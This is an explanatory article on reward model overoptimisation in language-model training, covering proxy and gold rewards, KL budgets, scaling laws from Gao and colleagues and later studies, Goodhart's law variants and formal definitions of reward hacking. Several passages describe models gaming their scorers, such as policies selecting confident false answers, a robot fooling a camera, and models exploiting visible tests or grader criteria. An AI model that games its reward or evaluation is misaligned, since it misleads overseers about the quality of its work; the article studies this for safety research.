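# Reward model overoptimisation and the gaming of publicly known evaluation criteria

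## What is a proxy reward, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

A proxy reward is a score that developers use to train and select language models in place of the quality they want, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which is slow and expensive to judge directly. Examples include the predicted approval of human raters, a mark from another model, and the share of software tests that a program passes. A proxy may track quality well over ordinary answers but badly over the few that score highest, and optimisation favours those few. Overoptimisation occurs when developers push so hard on a proxy that its score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls. A related problem arises when the models under test, or the people who build them, know the scoring criteria in advance, as they do with a published benchmark.

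### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning human preferences into a score. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call this model a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from the tax office and asks what it means. The developers sample two answers from the policy, and an annotator picks the better one without scoring either. The developers collect many thousands of these choices.

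Next comes the reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The developers fit it to the choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write it in this form:

$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(R_i-R_j)/\beta\right)}$$

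Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. With $\beta = 1$, two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, an answer with a reward one point higher wins 73% of the time, and an answer with a reward two points higher wins 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model scores the annotator's chosen answer one point above the other, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31; if it scores the chosen answer one point below, the penalty is 1.31. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them.

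In the last stage, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Annotators no longer take part. The reward model's score is now the proxy reward, so the policy also learns from the reward model's errors about what annotators prefer.

To find out how much damage this does, an experimenter needs to compare the proxy with a better measure, called the gold reward, which nobody observes in ordinary training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold model's scores. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. "Gold"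 refers only to the model's role in the experiment, and a 6-billion-parameter model still makes errors, so people might dislike answers that it scores highly.

### Measuring how hard one has optimised

The usual yardstick for optimisation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the policy it started as. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

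where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the new one. The unit is the nat. A policy that gave two answers equal chances and now gives them 90% and 10% has moved 0.37 nats. If it now always gives an answer that used to have a 1% chance, it has moved ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues describe the whole of RLHF in these terms: make the expected proxy reward as large as possible without spending more than a fixed budget of KL.

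Best-of-n sampling is a way to optimise without training the policy. The developer draws n answers, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the top one. The KL divergence of this procedure depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

Overoptimisation is easy to work out by hand for best-of-n. Suppose the starting policy gives three kinds of answer to the tax question, in invented proportions. 60% are vague and leave out the deadline, and both the proxy and the gold reward score them 0. Another 39% are correct and complete, and both rewards score them 1. The remaining 1% are long, confident and wrong, citing a rule that does not exist. The gold reward scores these −1, but the proxy scores them 2, because the fuller and more confident answer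 was usually the better one in the comparisons and annotators rarely saw answers like these. If small differences in wording change the scores slightly, so that no two answers tie, the averages are as follows.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.63 | −0.27 |
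| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Up to about six draws, selection mostly replaces vague answers with correct ones. After that, few vague answers remain, and each further draw mainly raises the chance of selecting a wrong but impressive answer. The proxy reward rises throughout. Overoptimisation is the part of the table beyond the peak in the right-hand column. Real reward models have flaws of many sizes, and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured are smoother, but they also rise and then fall.

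KL divergence is a useful measure of optimisation for comparing two runs of the same method, but much less useful for comparing two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a good deal.

### Goodhart's law

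The general observation is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, choosing whichever measure of money had so far moved most steadily with national income. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned post on a central-banking blog that appears to reproduce an account by the British economist Charles Goodhart, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as "any observed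 statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. The blog post calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples comes from a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970. The organisers paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that, under ordinary teaching, achievement tests may well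 be good indicators of what pupils have learned.

Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, rendered Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about examinations and audit in British universities, drew on Hoskin for the wording most people now know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces the sentence to her article. Goodhart's own remark was narrower and concerned a statistical relationship that a central bank wanted to exploit. The popular wording is also too strong for reward models. In the tax example the proxy is an excellent target for the first six draws, and the practical question is how long a proxy stays a good target and why it stops being one. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the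 possible reasons into four kinds.

### Overfitting, reward hacking and gaming

Overoptimisation is different from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same sort, so a held-out test exposes it. The reward model in the tax example would pass such a test. On pairs of answers from the starting policy, it ranks the wrong answer higher only when exactly one of the two is an impressive falsehood. That happens in about 2 pairs in 100, so its accuracy is about 98%. It fails when selection changes the mix of answers, so that impressive falsehoods go from 1% of the answers to nearly all of them. Held-out tests still have some value, as Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are about equally robust to optimisation. But a good result on answers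 from the starting policy doesn't show at what point further optimisation starts to make the answers worse.

Reward hacking is a looser term, and authors disagree about it. Aouad and colleagues use it as another name for overoptimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal treatment, and what they define is a property of two reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set under consideration for which

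$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, it must be possible to improve by the proxy and get worse by the true reward.

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more. Leaving out a room can therefore be harmless, but a proxy that includes every room can still be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that values them equally ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

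Even the harmless case depends on the robot making all-or-nothing choices. If it can act at random, it could clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, or clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5. The first option scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but lower on the owner's values (0.6 against 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or the two rank all policies identically. A learned reward model will hardly ever meet that condition, so nearly every proxy in use is hackable in their sense. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, even though a given training run may never come near such a change.

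Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), set a threshold closer to what concerns a developer. They call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The tax example meets the definition because proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.83 over the starting policy's answers, but the policy that scores best on the proxy always gives the false answer and averages a gold reward of −1, compared with 0.38 for the starting policy. Gold reward can pass its peak without falling below this threshold. Between about 7 and 36 draws, the selected answers are worse than at the peak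 but still better than unselected ones, so there is overoptimisation without a net loss.

Overoptimisation means that the average proxy reward rises while the average gold reward falls. Reward hacking here means the behaviour of getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing what the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. Hacking can become more common while the average gold reward is still improving. In the tax example, the share of impressive falsehoods rises from 1% to 6% by the time the average gold reward peaks, and anyone who watched only that average would miss the increase.

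Gaming is broader than both and covers any change in behaviour, by a model or a person, that raises a score without raising what the score is meant to measure. The Texarkana contractors gamed a test, and a software firm games a review when it tunes its product to the reviewer's checklist.

### How the criteria can be known

Gaming of this kind often does not require anybody to know the criteria. A policy can adapt to them through scores alone, since training makes high-scoring answers more common whatever the reason for the score. In best-of-n sampling the policy does not change, and the false tax answers are selected only because they score highest. Gaming can occur even in a system that cannot know what the test measures. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit that researchers evolved to act as an oscillator, but which instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of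 nearby computers.

Criteria can be "public" in three ways. Developers may show them to the model within the task, for instance by putting the marking scheme for the tax answer in the prompt or leaving a program's tests in a folder the model can read. The model may also be exposed to the criteria outside the task, through its training data or other agents' work. For example, a forum post might explain that a certain grader gives higher scores to answers that cite legislation, or another agent might leave notes on what scored well. Finally, developers and the public may know the criteria when the model has not been exposed to them. A company that has read the marking scheme of a tax benchmark can collect practice questions to match it, or release whichever version of its model scores best. The Texarkana pupils were in the same position as the model in this third case, because the contractors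 could teach to the test whether or not the pupils knew how the contractors were paid.

In practice these situations overlap, because a benchmark that people discuss online soon appears in training text. They still need different remedies. Removing the marking scheme from the prompt does not stop a developer who has read it from tailoring a model to it, and even complete secrecy would not prevent adaptation based on scores alone.

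## How far can a reward model be optimised before real quality falls?

Most later work on this question imitates an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model instead of people because it cost less. Fitting a curve to the rise and fall of quality requires measuring small differences at many points, and people would have to compare many answers for each point.

### The founding experiment

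All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the prompts were the varied instructions that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF. In each of the 100,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues labelled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

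They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They shifted and scaled the gold rewards so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. A gold reward of 0.8 therefore means that the gold model scores the optimised answers, on average, 0.8 standard deviations higher than the starting policy's. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

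### Two laws and their peaks

The curves turned out to have a simple shape when Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning respectively, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the noise parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula. The law for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but they fitted or extrapolated worse.

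The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

(A figure caption in the paper labels the maximum best-of-n score α/2β, but that expression gives the distance at which the maximum occurs, not its height.)

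The coefficients in this example are invented. For best-of-n, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which is 4 nats. For reinforcement learning, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is 20 nats. The table shows both curves past their peaks.

| KL divergence (nats) | Draws that best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
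|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5.9 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.42 | 0.90 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.39 |

Under the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about four nats, so the compute required usually stops a developer long before overoptimisation erases the gain in real quality. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the runs Gao and colleagues did without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

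The laws also give the share of the peak gain that a developer loses by missing the peak, and this share does not depend on the coefficients. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 9% of the peak gain under best-of-n and 5% under reinforcement learning. Going on to twice the ideal loses 17% and 8%. Moderate errors therefore lose little of the gain, and stopping too early loses less than stopping too late. The whole gain disappears at four times the ideal KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

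Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula more strictly than their reinforcement-learning formula. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so it successfully predicted results they had not yet seen. They fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the early part of each run and checked it on the rest, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen whole runs when they chose the formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is a practical problem because it is the only curve a developer can watch during ordinary training.

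### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Because β is in an exponent in the formula for the peak, small changes in β can move the peak a long way. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.07. A small error in estimating β therefore produces a large error in the recommended stopping point.

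More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons was substantially better. Above the threshold, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, α and β showed no clear pattern as the amount of data changed, and Gao and colleagues offered no formula for the relationship.

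"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. Policy size made less difference than the researchers had expected, given that a more capable policy might find a reward model's flaws sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This held with both a small and a large reward model, but two policy sizes are a weak basis for predictions about policies hundreds of times larger.

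In reinforcement learning, developers commonly reduce the reward by a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, to keep the policy from moving too far. Gao and colleagues set this KL penalty to zero in their main runs and then varied it. They found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised policy settled at some distance, with about the same gold reward that an unpenalised policy had when it passed the same point. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It increased the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

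### What the experiment leaves out

The main limitation is that the experiment does not measure the gold model's own errors, which one of the paper's examples shows can be large. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold reward on this prompt fell and then recovered, so the smooth curves exist only as averages over many prompts.

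The proxy and gold reward models shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. The results come from a single set of instructions, although similar-looking curves appeared in a separate question-answering setting. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they expected that the scaling laws might break down for policies that could. They were judging GPT-3 models in 2022, so the laws offer little assurance about much stronger systems.

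### Methods without a separate reward model

If the trouble lies in the reward model, one might hope to escape it by not training one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods adjust the policy straight from the recorded choices. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, they compute a margin

$$m = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right],$$

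which grows as the policy makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start. DPO minimises −ln of 1/(1 + e^−m), the same penalty that developers use to fit a reward model. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) minimises (m − 1)² and so aims at a fixed margin. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. In all three, a smaller λ allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

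Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the three methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven values of λ for each. They used a win rate in place of a gold reward. This was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's.

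Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as gold rewards did under ordinary RLHF. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest policy showed signs of overoptimisation almost at once. The largest was the least prone to it and showed little or none under IPO.

This effect of policy size need not contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because the two experiments vary different things. In DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. One would therefore expect a benefit from size, given the earlier results on reward models.

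The law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well. The data therefore support win rates that rise and then fall as d grows, but do not favour either law. *RePO* (2025) reports an equally good fit for a method that also drops the reference policy, again with GPT-4 win rates as the gold standard.

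Rafailov and colleagues found that ordinary training statistics did not predict the decline. Under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in picking the preferred answer had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. Under IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

A developer cannot assume that a KL budget that worked for one model will work for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examines Pythia policies trained without a penalty on distance from the starting policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely at KL divergences that did not immediately harm the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies.

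### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad and colleagues take up the matter that the earlier work had left untidy, namely how the KL budget K should depend on the number M of comparisons behind the reward model. They begin with a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the stock is relevant to any given prompt. The starting policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to reward. They prove that no policy which uses M comparisons and stays within K nats can improve the average gold reward by more than

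$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This bound comes from two separate limits, one of which is the limit on KL divergence. Raising the average of a normal distribution by z standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least z²/2 nats, so K nats allow a rise of at most √(2K) standard deviations. (In the proof, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the smallest value of that expression is σ√(2K).) This square-root relationship matches the initial rise of the curves in the 2022 experiment.

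The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and on average about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one of them brings only the average reward. However good the reward model, the policy can therefore do no better than find the best of about 2pM answers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean.

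Because of the logarithm, extra data supports only a little extra optimisation: each tenfold increase raises the data limit by about 2.3 nats. If p is 0.01, for example, the limit with 10,000 comparisons is 5.3 nats and the greatest possible gain is 3.3 standard deviations. These rise to 7.6 nats and 3.9 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons, and to 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations with a million. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase K in line with ln(pM), since a smaller K leaves information in the data unused and a larger K risks overoptimisation.

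The advice concerns the rate of growth and doesn't give a number to use in a training run. The argument that the bound is nearly attainable uses M comparisons to cover every pair among about √(2M) answers. These comparisons give a full ranking, or a good estimate of one if the labels are noisy, and the policy can pick the best relevant answer from it. The resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound when the budgets are very large, but the gap can be much wider at realistic sizes. With a million comparisons and p = 0.01, the bound allows 9.9 nats, while the ranking supports only about 2.6. There is also no obvious way to measure p, which is a stylised quantity.

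The theory is also better at explaining why quality plateaus than why it falls. In the near-attainable case, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the comparisons. Optimising it too hard brings no further benefit, but it can't make the average answer worse. Quality falls only if the reward model also makes errors that aren't due to a lack of information.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the predicted dependence on data with real models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and sampled 600 answers to each from a single policy, giving 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons in total. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, which amounts to about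 8 nats of optimisation, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached within that range.

That peak grew very nearly in proportion to √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test distinguished these two forms only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Adding noise that changed about a third of the labels made the fits slightly worse and the two forms hard to distinguish again. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the exact square root.

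The study's design limits what the results show about choosing K. The researchers located each peak with the gold reward, which a developer does not have, so they tested how high the peak is but not whether a budget of ln(pM) would find it. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Instead of training policies, they used best-of-n and a second method that reweights the sampled answers to imitate what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

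### Judges, and the missing human raters

Many developers now replace the reward model's numerical score with the verdict of a language model that reads two answers and picks one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied such judges in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned in writing first. During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on that choice.

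At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained under the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies by Elo, based on the gold judge's verdicts, where a higher rating means more wins against the other policies. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy peaked at 961 under the verdict-only judge and at 803 under the reasoning judge. The latter policy then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a policy rated 302 points below another wins about 15% of their comparisons. A policy trained under an untrained judge of the same size and kind as the reasoning judge was at 542 by that step.

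The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so this doesn't show that written reasoning harms a judge. The results do extend the earlier findings. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy it trained. More training could also make a judge more accurate on a fixed test but less useful as a source of reward. A developer who picks a judge by its test accuracy may therefore pick one that allows less optimisation.

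All of this evidence uses models in place of human judges. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, observe that nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic gold rewards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which examines retraining in rounds, also uses a simulated gold model, with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o made the judgements in what Dai and colleagues call a human evaluation. They trained a policy with PPO against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, whose score rose throughout. The policy's Elo rating went from 1,178 at the start to 1,182 after 79 steps and 1,164 after 158. They describe the drop as severe, yet the final policy still won 47% of its comparisons with both the starting policy and the policy at step 79.

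Studies use human raters far less often than synthetic gold models. Rafailov and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm as a user study that found overoptimisation, so the effect is not purely an artefact of synthetic gold models. But the synthetic experiments cannot establish where quality peaks when people are the judges. Even a large human study would miss part of the problem because, as Gao and colleagues point out, annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. If the reward model has learned the same mistake, human ratings could keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse.

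## Why do the score and the goal come apart?

Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) finds a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained policies on a reward that measured only length, and these policies still achieved most of the improvement that RLHF usually brings. Either longer answers are better, or the evaluations also favour length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method for removing the bias but notes that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the correct correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

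Length can make the score diverge from quality in each of the four ways Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Noise in the score

In the regressional case, the score equals quality plus an unrelated error. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality but the reward model adds points for it anyway. Let quality and error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5, because quality and error vary equally and on average each contributes half of the score. For other variances, Gao and colleagues give a formula that, with both means at zero, becomes

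$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

The best of 10 answers has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 averages 4.6 and 2.3. The score overstates quality, but quality keeps rising by half a point for each extra point of score. A noisier error only lowers that rate, to a quarter of a point if the error's variance is 3. Noise of this kind can't explain a fall in quality, so Gao and colleagues conclude that their experiment must involve a different kind of error.

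Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Here, the developer should halve every score. That corrects the developer's forecast but doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the developer still picks the same one.

### Extrapolation

Now suppose that length does improve an answer, up to a point. Let x be the length in hundreds of words, and let quality be x − 0.1x². If annotators have compared only answers of up to 200 words, a reward model could learn the straight line 0.8x, which is never wrong by more than 0.1 over that range. Quality peaks at 2.5 for an answer of 500 words, returns to zero at 1,000 words and keeps falling. The learned score keeps rising, from 4 at 500 words to 8 at 1,000.

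This is extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves the answers into a region where the learned relationship fails. In the example, the reward model has learned too simple a formula. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A chat window that cut off long answers would create such a boundary for length.

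Gao and colleagues think that extremal errors cause most of the fall in their curves, though they didn't isolate them. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional errors to interpolation and extremal errors to extrapolation, and describes extremal errors as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

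In the tax example, quality rose before it fell because the proxy overrated only answers that were rare at the start. But the true reward can also fall from the outset, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows for best-of-n with an invented proxy whose error lies close to the starting policy's usual behaviour.

### Causes and incentives

Length and quality may also be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how much information the writer has. Anyone who picks the longest of several ordinary answers then tends to get a well-informed one. But a policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them better informed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, which requires an intervention on the system and not just selection within it. In their example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking. This may raise scores on two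 tests, but it is likely to weaken the correlation between them.

Best-of-n only chooses among existing answers, while reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes, but the evidence is mixed on whether best-of-n does better as a result. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward, but later reached a higher peak gold reward. They also expect causal errors to look much like regressional ones in their data. Useless padding, for example, lowers quality only if it burdens the reader or displaces better material.

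Adversarial Goodhart differs from the other categories because it involves another party with its own aims. That party can exploit noise, extremes or causal links. For example, a company might learn that a public ranking of chatbots favours long answers and lengthen its product's answers to match. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it. A model that deliberately exploits its scorer also belongs here.

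### Heavy-tailed errors

The result that noise never makes quality fall depends on the shape of the noise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask how often extreme values occur. A variable is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

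A normal variable is light-tailed. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed case.

Their central theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. The proof is to move a little probability onto answers with enormous proxy rewards. For example, suppose the chance that an answer's proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The rewards above any threshold then average 1.5 times the threshold. In each row of the table, the average proxy reward rises by about 15.

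| Threshold | Starting chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

If the reward were normal with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats. In the last row, the policy changes about one answer in 100,000. If true quality is light-tailed, this hardly affects average quality, and the whole gain in proxy reward comes from error. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee that a high proxy reward reflects better answers.

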